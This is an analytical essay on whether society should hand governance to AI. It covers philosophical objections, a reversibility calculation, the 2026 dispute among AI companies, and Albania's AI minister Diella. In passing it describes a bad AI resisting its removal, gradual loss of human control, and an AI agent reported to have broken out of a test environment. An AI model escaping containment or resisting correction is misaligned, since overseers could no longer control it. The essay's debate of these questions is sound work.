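Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the handover view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. According to Parekh, she formed these estimates after spending her first weeks in San Francisco talking to people in and around the companies. They are impressions, with no sample or margin of error. They may also be too high, because a newcomer tends to meet people who like to talk, and those with startling opinions about the end of human rule probably talk about them more than their colleagues do.

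The words "some version" also cover both people who look forward to a benevolent superintelligence and people who are only resigned to one. Williams repeats the figure as the share of the AI safety community that "supports handover", which is a stronger claim. The employee Teslo met would count towards her estimate, but it would be odd to call him a supporter.

Williams thinks the view is mainstream among effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and who have a lot of influence in AI safety. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Williams is campaigning against handover, so he isn't a neutral judge of how common the view is, but Teslo came to similar conclusions,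 and Alexander defended the idea under his own name. It is clearly more than a fringe view in these circles, though nobody has measured how many people hold it.

### Experts and bosses

Even if Teslo's doubts about benevolence were answered, and an AI did know better than any human government what would be good for people, David Estlund would still object to letting it rule. Estlund, whose criticism of rule by experts Danaher adapted, argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people doesn't entitle someone to give them orders. A doctor may know that her patient should stop smoking, and he may be foolish to ignore her, but that doesn't entitle her to confiscate his cigarettes.

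Estlund thinks that power over people needs a justification that people of every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. This objection applies even to a very clever AI. A devout Catholic and a committed atheist could agree that an AI is a better mathematician than anyone alive, and each could still refuse to accept its judgement about abortion. Estlund adds that experts may share an unidentified bias that does more harm than their expertise does good. A few AI systems, trained by a few companies on much the same text, could easily share such a bias.

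The best answer to Estlund's objection is that people often make experts their bosses by consent, as passengers do when they board a ship and put themselves under the captain's orders. A handoverist can grant that knowledge gives nobody the right to rule, and argue that an AI's right would come from the human decision to hand over control, with its knowledge serving only as the reason for that decision. The objection would still defeat the claim to rule of an AI that seized power because it knew best, but it would be much weaker against an AI that people had chosen.

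Estlund's own theory gives the handoverist a little support. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger hasn't agreed to take orders, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund thinks this is enough to bind him. If an AI could end most disease and war, a handoverist might argue that refusing its authority would be wrong in the same way, so even those who voted no would have to accept it.

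In both examples, however, the authority ends. The passengers leave the ship at the next port, and the flight attendant loses any special power over them once the ambulances arrive. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that a person cannot validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. Consenting to a godlike AI that nobody could ever dismiss looks uncomfortably similar, except that the people who consented would also be giving up their grandchildren's freedom. The answer to Estlund therefore works rather well for an AI president with a fixed term, but badly for the arrangement Alexander seems to like most.

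### What reversibility is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether people can take control back. Suppose human rule is worth 60, rule by a good AI is worth 100 and rule by a bad AI is worth 0, and let *p* be the chance that the AI is good.

If nobody can reverse the handover, it is worth 100 × *p* on average. That exceeds 60 only if *p* is above 60%, so people who think the AI is only slightly more likely than not to be good should keep human rule.

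If people can reverse a bad handover and, after the damage and disruption, end up with a result worth 50, the average becomes 100 × *p* + 50 × (1 − *p*), or 50 + 50 × *p*. That is more than 60 when *p* is above 20%. The threshold falls by two thirds, even though the AI is no better than before, because a mistake now lowers the result by 10 instead of 60.

This favours arrangements that people can undo, but it assumes that undoing them works. A bad AI would have good reason to prevent its removal, so reversal is most likely to fail when people need it. If reversal worked only half the time, a bad handover would be worth 25 on average and the threshold would rise to about 47%. If it worked four times in five, the threshold would be about 33%. An institution that people could reverse in theory but not in practice, such as a court whose judges always defer to the software, should count as irreversible.

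The calculation also leaves out any value self-government has apart from its results. Someone who thinks it is worth 10 to people should score human rule at 70 and require a 70% chance of a good AI before an irreversible handover. Someone who puts it at 40 or more should never agree to one, even if the AI is certain to be good. Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Teslo is probably about this number, and no amount of progress in alignment would settle it.

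Handoverists object that 60 is too high. If superintelligence is coming anyway and humans can't control it, trying to keep human rule might be worth only 20, and even an irreversible handover would be the better choice once the chance of a good AI passed 20%. This is the resigned employee's argument in numbers, and it depends heavily on his belief that nobody can stop the technology.

The sums also compare handing over now with never doing so, when people could wait. Suppose the chance of a good AI is 70%. An irreversible handover today would be worth 70, which beats the 60 for human rule. But if some years of research would let people tell a good AI from a bad one, they could hand over only if it was good and keep human rule otherwise, for an average of 88. Waiting would mean losing whatever a good AI could have done in the meantime, including the lives it might have saved. It also works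 only if nobody else builds a superintelligence first.

### Handover in *AI 2040*

Three months before Alexander's essay, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for waiting, presented as a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors. Alexander admires the team, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) compares to wizards. Teslo considers their proposal the most concrete account of handover.

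In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI developers must publish all their research so that other countries can see what is happening and enforce limits, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but does not expect it to happen.

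Alexander's essay is mostly about what future to aim for, while *AI 2040* is largely about how to get there in a condition to choose well. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the present race continues, humans will probably lose control of AI. Even if a company aligned its AIs, a tiny group, or possibly one person, would effectively command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, and some of the options the AIs offered would amount to taking over the world. If that group satisfied itself that its AI was fit to rule, it would technically meet Alexander's condition. Public research and many competing companies would at least let outsiders check the decision.

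Most people would not get a vote under the plan. Two governments would make the agreement on behalf of everybody else, and one of them does not hold competitive national elections. Citizens of other countries might be safer and better informed without having any more say than they have now.

The plan preserves some ability to reverse course, at least for a while. The countries deliberately enter what the forecasters call "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase that echoes the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. As long as governments can destroy one another's AI hardware, some humans can still stop an AI that has gone wrong. A superintelligence in charge of defence might be able to prevent this, so people would need to be sure they could trust it before giving it that job.

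## The November 2026 dispute between AI companies over human control

Alexander and Teslo debated handover as essayists, with no power to bring it about. In November 2026, AI company executives who might have that power joined the debate. By the end of the month, leaders of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all spoken against handing society over to AI. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accused his rivals of offering empty slogans, and critics doubted that any of the companies knew how to avoid a handover.

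### Dean Ball's "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI policy, gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that most of the industry now assumes AI will outgrow human intelligence and gradually take charge of companies and governments. He said he despised this assumption, which he called a silent consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it is good.

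Ball argued that people who hold this view have been wrong about timing. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is a fair point, but employment is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, because a tax inspector can keep the job while signing every audit order that a computer drafts.

He conceded that he might be wrong. If companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, he thought society might have to give up "many foundational tenets of liberalism". His OpenAI colleague roon thinks organisations already face that kind of pressure. Ball would like people to use AI to expand their own abilities, but they can keep doing so only if it doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

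He also complained that the industry has no positive vision of its future institutions. His own team had made a start on one in August. In its founding post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argued that AI could free rulers from needing soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, even while elections carried on. His principles included that human institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs", and that when an AI does something risky to bystanders, it should be possible to trace the act to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. A legislature could write the second principle into law, which would give victims somebody to sue. But it would not keep people in charge, because the responsible person might approve whatever the AI suggested.

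On 18 November OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were Ball's and not necessarily the company's. A week later Ball told the news site Axios that the view he had described was extraordinarily common "in AI safety circles". At Harvard he had attributed it to the whole industry, which presumably includes OpenAI. The narrower description fits Anthropic better, since it has closer ties to those circles.

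### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

Axios ran that quotation on 25 November in a story about Anthropic. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Some employees had come to agree that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they argue, people should drive much less. They think it would likewise be irrational or even unethical to refuse to give control to an AI that had proved better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

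Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..." He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a central authority might decide faster but that this would not justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). OpenAI's Sam Altman had used the same words about a gradual handover at a *New York Times* conference earlier that month.

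Amodei's denial contradicts little of the report. Mills had described employees' opinions, and Amodei answered for himself. He also denied the phrase "free will", which was in the headline, but the main claim in the text was about "some decision-making power", which anyone who lets an AI write software gives it. Mowshowitz called the framing uncharitable for this reason, and asked readers what they thought his own coding session with Claude was doing at that moment. He also judged the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Axios stood by its story.

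Mills supported the story with Amodei's past remarks, some of which are less striking in context. In November 2024, Amodei predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". He was talking about research laboratories, where an AI might one day replace the professor who supervises graduate students. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes the remark without this context, which makes it sound like a forecast about society.

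In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he said that people really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. That is a strong claim, and a broad one if it extends beyond areas like driving and medicine. But he has also said that people will often want "to stay in charge" even if that leads to worse decisions, so he does not judge government purely by its results.

Two other remarks by Amodei come closer to the subject of government. Also in February, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described a possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He added that this judgement could derive from human values, but an AI that decided who got what would be doing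 much of a government's work. Amodei was speculating and did not recommend this arrangement. He also mentioned other possibilities and warned that all of them could have plenty of problems.

### The "god in a box" slide

The Axios story cited a slide that described the better world Anthropic had in mind as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." Mills calls it a product vision slide from "several years ago" that came to light during litigation, but gives neither a year nor an author. Mowshowitz looked for anything in the record that contradicted Amodei's denial and found a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. He doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval.

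These may be the same slide, since both descriptions point to the company's early years, but a product vision and a safety policy are different subjects. The 2023 date is therefore plausible but not established. The words could be a sincere hope, a joke or a warning. If the date is right, someone at Anthropic was thinking in these terms about three years before the dispute, but the slide is weak evidence of what the company's chief executive wanted in 2026.

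### Automating tasks and giving up government

Amodei's main defence was that Axios had confused letting AI govern with letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. He gave driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as examples of such tasks, and said that more automation is clearly desirable in many of these cases and would save lives. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that even for such tasks, Amodei thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to reduce disruption to jobs.

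The distinction is a good one, and it is a reply to the argument from self-driving cars. Everybody agrees that a car should arrive without hitting anyone, and crash statistics measure how well it does. The passenger still chooses where to go. No similar statistics can measure how well a finance minister divides money between hospitals and schools, because people disagree about what the money is for. Evidence that AI drives better than people is therefore not evidence that it should decide a country's goals.

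But if AI does enough small tasks, it can end up governing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of society even if no AI sought power. They say that once economies, cultures and states no longer depended on people, they would lose a reason to look after them. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence politics, which makes it harder for a government to intervene.

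Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI forecast tax revenue, then draft the budget, and then answer legislators' questions about the draft. None of these tasks is governing, but after a few years the minister might be choosing between options that nobody in the ministry could check. Parliament could reject the budget, but it would probably have to ask the same AI for another one. The leader of an AI company could sincerely oppose government by AI and still sell all of these services.

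Amodei named recursive self-improvement as one area where "we may want limits". He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", but The Straits Times points out that he did not say where to draw the line. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that each version of Claude directly accelerates development of the next, and that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Building a model also requires deciding which experiments to run and whether to release the result. But ruling out only "fully" autonomous development is a very weak limit, because the process would not be fully autonomous even if people did just 1% of the work.

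### What Claude's constitution requires

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in things it finds wrong, but it should not lie to the people legitimately responsible for it, sabotage their work, or resist being retrained or shut down. Anthropic asks Claude to give this priority even over its broader ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and might leave Claude with bad values that neither Claude nor anybody else had noticed.

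These provisions are meant for the current period of AI development, and Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to seize control. It also urges people to be extremely careful about granting AI high-stakes power that they could not take back, and wants to avoid such decisions for now. Humans would make the decision to hand over control, so a perfectly obedient Claude would not prevent it.

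This oversight is also largely by Anthropic, whose official decision-making processes have the final say when the people instructing Claude disagree about safety. Amodei has suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution, but said he would not do this today because legislation is so slow. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and that nobody voted for it. This is a good objection to Amodei's claim that he wants AI "governed by legitimate democratic processes", though it applies equally to his competitors.

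### What the companies had to gain

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CP24's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). OpenAI had published Ball's essay the day before. Three days after the listing, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, posted that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". On the day of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares dipped below their listing-day price. There is no evidence that OpenAI timed the essay to hurt the listing, and Ball had given the lecture almost a month earlier. But Mowshowitz reads "top AI executives" in the Axios story as largely code for a line that OpenAI often spreads.

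All the companies had reasons to distance themselves from the idea of handing decisions over to AI. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated with such talk because they feared it would feed a public backlash. Politicians had begun to use the issue. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." Altman said that telling people they would have to lose "all agency and control and voice in the future" to cure cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". That objection is about public reaction, though he may well also think the trade wrong.

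Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", writing that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans, Constantin reports. Suleyman had a slogan of his own, though. A year earlier he had set up a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has less reason than most companies to want either to lose the argument.

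Amodei's accusation is hard to dismiss, because every large AI company is selling models that do more and more without supervision. But that includes Anthropic, whose products, by his own account, don't differ much from the others'. A commercial motive also doesn't make a statement false. Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, also disavowed the silent consensus.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

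Five days after the Axios report, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

They propose two principles for all frontier AI companies. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second principle is that a company should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people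 can still monitor what the models are doing.

To measure progress OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

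perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Take a passage of three words to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. (In practice models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

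OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". As a shared measure, it has the advantages of being a single number and taking little compute to calculate. But a fair comparison of two companies' models would require testing them on the same text, which neither had seen in training. Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes an AI dangerous. The same model can do far more when it has tools, more time to think or a thousand copies to work with, and none of these changes how well it predicts a passage. It also isn't obvious how to express a limit "relative to people" in perplexity, because people are poor at predicting the next word and language models overtook them years ago.

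Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the statement, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is a little harsh, because a rule that nobody may proceed without showing adequate safeguards would be severe if enforced, and might stop development altogether. But without a specific limit or anyone to enforce it, OpenAI could accept the principle and carry on as before.

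Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". A shared limit would slow the leading company, which many people think is Anthropic, so the proposal also suits OpenAI commercially.

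OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable an AI can be, whereas Amodei's suggestion would limit how AI gets built, by keeping people involved in making each new generation. Amodei's rule would permit an AI vastly more intelligent than any person as long as people had supervised its construction. OpenAI's would forbid such an AI even if human engineers had written every line of its code. Someone worried that people could no longer understand or overrule AI should probably prefer OpenAI's version, provided that anyone can find a better measure of capability than perplexity.

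### Whether anyone has a plan

Two critics replied in early December. On the 5th Williams gave two reasons for not believing Amodei: support for handover is a reasonable inference from his writing, and other leaders at Anthropic have endorsed it much more explicitly. The other leaders' views are relevant to what the company might do, since its chief executive doesn't decide everything alone, but they are weak evidence of what he believes. The inference from his writing seems too strong, because Williams defines handoverism as wanting an all-powerful AI to have ultimate control of humanity's future, and none of the remarks in the Axios story goes that far.

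Mowshowitz's charge, published the day before, is that "The Plan is No Plan". He doesn't accuse Amodei of lying. He writes that most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want a handover but have nothing better, so they use pleasant words about democracy and hope that wiser AIs will help everyone work something out. If he is right, it hardly matters who was sincere in November, because a company with no other way to live with superintelligence may end up with a handover even if it opposes one.

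Mowshowitz tests the charge on a proposal by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI who wants people to stay in control. People would use AI to monitor AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type but thinks it confirms his point, because Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. Avoiding this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak knows no good way to set or implement one.

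Some invented numbers show why the rate matters so much. Suppose each generation of AI has to check that the next is aligned, and each check has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that ten checks in a row are all right is only about 60%. If more time between generations made each check 99% likely to be right, that chance would rise to about 90%, though people would still be relying on AI to judge whether AI can be trusted.

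OpenAI's thresholds supply part of what Barak's scheme lacks. They would set when a company must stop (when people can no longer monitor its models) and what it must show before starting again. Together, the two proposals amount to a rough plan. If nobody could ever show that the safeguards were good enough, following it would mean not building superintelligence, the one alternative that Mowshowitz considers no worse than handover. His charge is therefore too sweeping as a criticism of the ideas, but he is right about enforcement, because the companies have agreed on no limit and nobody has the job of imposing one.

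The companies have taken some steps on their own, such as OpenAI's pause in September. On 30 November, Amodei published an essay on what AI legislation should contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that the essay also described what Anthropic had already done without waiting for legislation, including delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can reverse such steps at any time, and outsiders have trouble telling how much difference the steps make. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to require companies to report how much of their own research they have automated. Regulators would need at least that information to notice if people at a company had stopped supervising the research.

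## Albania's AI minister and AI candidates for office

Albania had an AI minister, at least in name, more than a year before the AI companies argued in public about handing over control. On 11 September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, a computer program depicted as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. Rama wanted Diella to keep corruption out of public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). In 2024, one man in England and another in Wyoming had run for office promising to let an AI guide or make their decisions. Unlike Alexander's President Claude, which is a thought experiment, these three cases had to fit into existing law.

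### What Diella is

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents and use most other public services. It directs people who need a certificate, for example, to the right service. According to the Albanian Government's official profile, Diella had 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. The website's existing software produced those documents, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds.

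The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft's help and runs it. OpenAI's language models, which Microsoft supplies through its cloud service, generate the answers, and AKSHI writes the models' instructions. The Albanian state and two American companies can therefore all change how Diella behaves. Outsiders can't easily tell what anyone has changed, since the government had offered no details of the training data, code or human supervision when DW looked into Diella after the appointment. In February 2026 Shehu found that Diella was still a chatbot. An IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told her there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

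A week after the appointment, Rama showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar, in its first appearance as a minister, said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Rama's Socialists approved the new government without the usual debate.

### The constitutional objection

Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), which treats the appointment as symbolic. AI World reports that the constitution's rules on appointing ministers don't mention AI. Rama's party could not change those rules alone, because an amendment needs 93 votes in parliament and the party had won 83 seats, according to Manila Bulletin (2025).

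The president's decree got around the problem. Article 2 gives Prime Minister Rama "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning of the Virtual Minister". Read literally, this puts Rama in charge of a project and does not appoint Diella to any post. If Diella made a bad decision, parliament could question Rama about it and vote him out.

That settles who is politically responsible, but a company that lost a contract through a software error would also want to know whom to sue and which rule the program had broken. Albanian law is vague about both. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, finds that 2024 changes to the procurement law allow the use of AI without making clear who is accountable for it. Hazizaj, a critic DW interviewed, made a similar complaint about the laws on personal data and the civil service.

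The constitutional objection looks correct, but it has had little practical effect so far because Diella has not used any ministerial power. It would matter a great deal if Diella began to award contracts, because a losing bidder could argue that Diella could not legally hold the office and that the award was therefore void.

### What Diella has done in procurement

There is no public evidence that Diella has evaluated a bid or chosen a winner. In September 2025, Rama said that this responsibility would pass from ministries to AI "step-by-step", according to Brussels Signal (2025). At a 2026 press conference, which the Albanian Government published, he described a system that had not yet been built. He said that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank, which finances projects of this kind, had just approved them without objections, and that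 the government was ready to start building.

Suppose a ministry wants to buy fifty ambulances. Officials have to find out what ambulances cost, specify what they need, set a maximum price, check each bidder's paperwork, compare the offers, pick one and make sure the ambulances arrive. Rama wants Diella to do nearly all of this. It would collect the bidders' documents from more than 40 public registries, so no official could tamper with them, and it would record every step. If anyone objected, people could review the whole process by hand from the beginning.

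This would be step three on the scale of delegation set out earlier, because the AI would decide and humans could overrule it afterwards. As of 2026, nobody has shown that Diella has reached even step one in procurement, which would mean advising officials on tenders.

In Paris in November 2026, Rama still described procurement run wholly by AI as an aim, according to 24 Orë's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that later that month Diella, still with the title of minister, presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, which is a spokesperson's job. At the United Nations in September, Rama had defended Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). A chatbot can certainly help with access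 to services, but that is a much smaller claim than saying it can make tenders incorruptible.

Albania may have made progress on tenders by reorganising its purchasing, without help from the AI minister. Rama said that a central purchasing body now runs tenders for the ministries, and that 23.5% of Albanian contracts attract only one bidder, compared with an average of 32.3% in the European Union. These are the government's own figures, and a rigged tender can have several bidders if some of them only pretend to compete.

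### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 a special court ordered house arrest for senior AKSHI officials. The measures covered eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, Tirana Times reports. Prosecutors suspect that officials and two businessmen rigged 19 tenders with a combined maximum value of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated contract values and used threats and violence against competitors.

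IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) describes alleged kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Police caught the two businessmen in the summer of 2026, one of them in France after he flew a light aircraft too close to a nuclear power plant.

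No court has ruled on the charges, and in mid-August prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. But when Diella's first year as an anti-corruption minister ended, the agency that built it was under investigation for corruption. ABC Color noted the irony in *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

### Would a machine be neutral?

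Rama's basic idea is sensible. A program gains nothing from a bribe and has no relatives to favor. Much corruption in procurement depends on officials being free to prefer one bid to another for reasons nobody else can check. A program that applied published criteria and recorded each step would reduce that freedom.

The allegations against AKSHI give a rough test of how far this would go. A program that compared prices across the market could probably spot an inflated contract, which would be a real gain. Choosing a winner in advance would also be harder, although someone could still write criteria that only one company could meet. If the program wrote the criteria, a company could instead bribe whoever wrote the program's instructions. In *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a *New York Times* report, Jakes asks whether someone could program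 Diella to ignore evidence of corruption. Someone obviously could, and nobody outside would know without access to the code and the records.

The registries are another weak point, because AKSHI manages both Diella and the state's databases. If someone there changed an entry to falsely show that a company owed taxes, even an impartial program would reject the company's bid. The government has set up a state-owned technology company, Albanian Digital Solutions, to work alongside the agency. This may put more trustworthy people in charge, but the system would still depend on their honesty.

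An impartial evaluator doesn't protect bidders from threats. If a gang frightens every other bidder into withdrawing, the program will correctly award the contract to the only company left. Rama's safeguard is a manual review, which starts only when somebody complains. The entrepreneur in the AKSHI case had complained, and prosecutors suspect that this is why someone kidnapped him. If a bidder is too scared to object, a system at step three works like one at step four. And since AKSHI ran some of its tenders as state secrets, the public record that Rama promises might not cover the contracts where it is most needed.

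Diella's neutrality between political parties is also in doubt. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for the 83 Socialist members of the 140-seat parliament. The government expected the assistants to be ready by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, reports that they would take notes, brief members on missed sessions and help with European law. The firm says they would also suggest strategic responses during debates, which a neutral official would not usually do for one party.

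A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats the criticism that Diella is "avatar democracy", in which accountability becomes a performance. This is a fair description of the video messages, but it would be less fair to the planned system if the government built it as Rama described. Even a biased program that recorded everything could leave prosecutors better evidence than an official who recorded nothing. The system would be an improvement, even if it weren't neutral, as long as it was harder to corrupt than the people it replaced, which may not be difficult in AKSHI's case.

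### AI Steve and VIC

In 2024, two candidates sought voters' approval before giving AI a role in government. Steve Endacott, a businessman who chaired an AI voice company called Neural Voice, ran for the British parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Visitors to his website could talk to an AI version of him at any hour, and the software turned their conversations into proposed policies. A panel of local people would then score the proposals, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament for what they supported, even if he disagreed.

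British law allows only a person to sit in Parliament, so Endacott was the legal candidate and would have taken the seat. On 4 July he won 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total, and came last.

Victor Miller went further when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming. He had built a chatbot called VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen, with OpenAI's technology. VIC would read the documents for city business and make all the decisions, while Miller would sign papers and attend meetings on its behalf. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a qualified voter may run for office, which rules out a chatbot. But Miller was a qualified voter, so local officials let him stand. He received 327 votes in the primary on 20 August, about 3%, and was eliminated.

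These results are poor evidence of what people think of AI in government, because almost any unknown independent would have done badly. Surveys measure this better. The campaigns are more useful as examples of who would have had control. Neural Voice could have changed how AI Steve's software summarised people's opinions, and a slanted summary could have determined which proposals the panel saw. But the panel had to approve each policy and Endacott had to cast each vote, which puts AI Steve at step two. No law would have made him keep his promise, but voters could have removed him at the next election, and he would have had to answer for AI Steve's mistakes.

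VIC is harder to place. Formally it was also at step two, because nothing would have happened until Miller signed. But if he had kept his word, he would have signed automatically. VIC would then have been at step three, because only other people, such as judges, the city council or voters at the next election, could have stopped a bad decision.

Miller could rewrite VIC's instructions, and so could the company that supplied the model. In June 2024 OpenAI shut down his chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning, though Miller kept running. If this had happened after he won, a private company in California would have removed the effective mayor of Cheyenne without a vote or a hearing. An ordinary software update could also have changed VIC's decisions without voters knowing.

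A Japanese party and the United Arab Emirates later announced plans to give AIs more senior titles than either candidate had sought. In September 2025 Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party with no seats in the national parliament, announced that an AI would become its leader. Koki Okumura, the doctoral student who had won the leadership contest, would act as the AI's assistant. The AI was to help decide how to share out the party's resources, but would not tell members what political positions to take. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. An adviser is only at step one, but the country's government does not face competitive national elections, so the public would have little say over how ministers used the AI's advice.

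### Who answers when a machine holds office

Officials in Albania, Britain and Wyoming all dealt with an AI in office by putting a human in its place. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, did the same in her lawsuit. She says she agreed only to a year as the chatbot on e-Albania, and she is seeking €1 million from the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and a private company that helped produce the avatar. She had no reason to sue Diella, which owns nothing and could not pay her. The government says her claim has no basis.

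Some lawyers have suggested that an AI could become a legal person, as a company is. A company can pay damages from its own money, and fines give its owners a reason to behave better. But taxpayers would have to pay an AI minister's damages, and it isn't clear that a fine would change its behavior. Its operators could retrain it or switch it off, but then they would be judging their own work.

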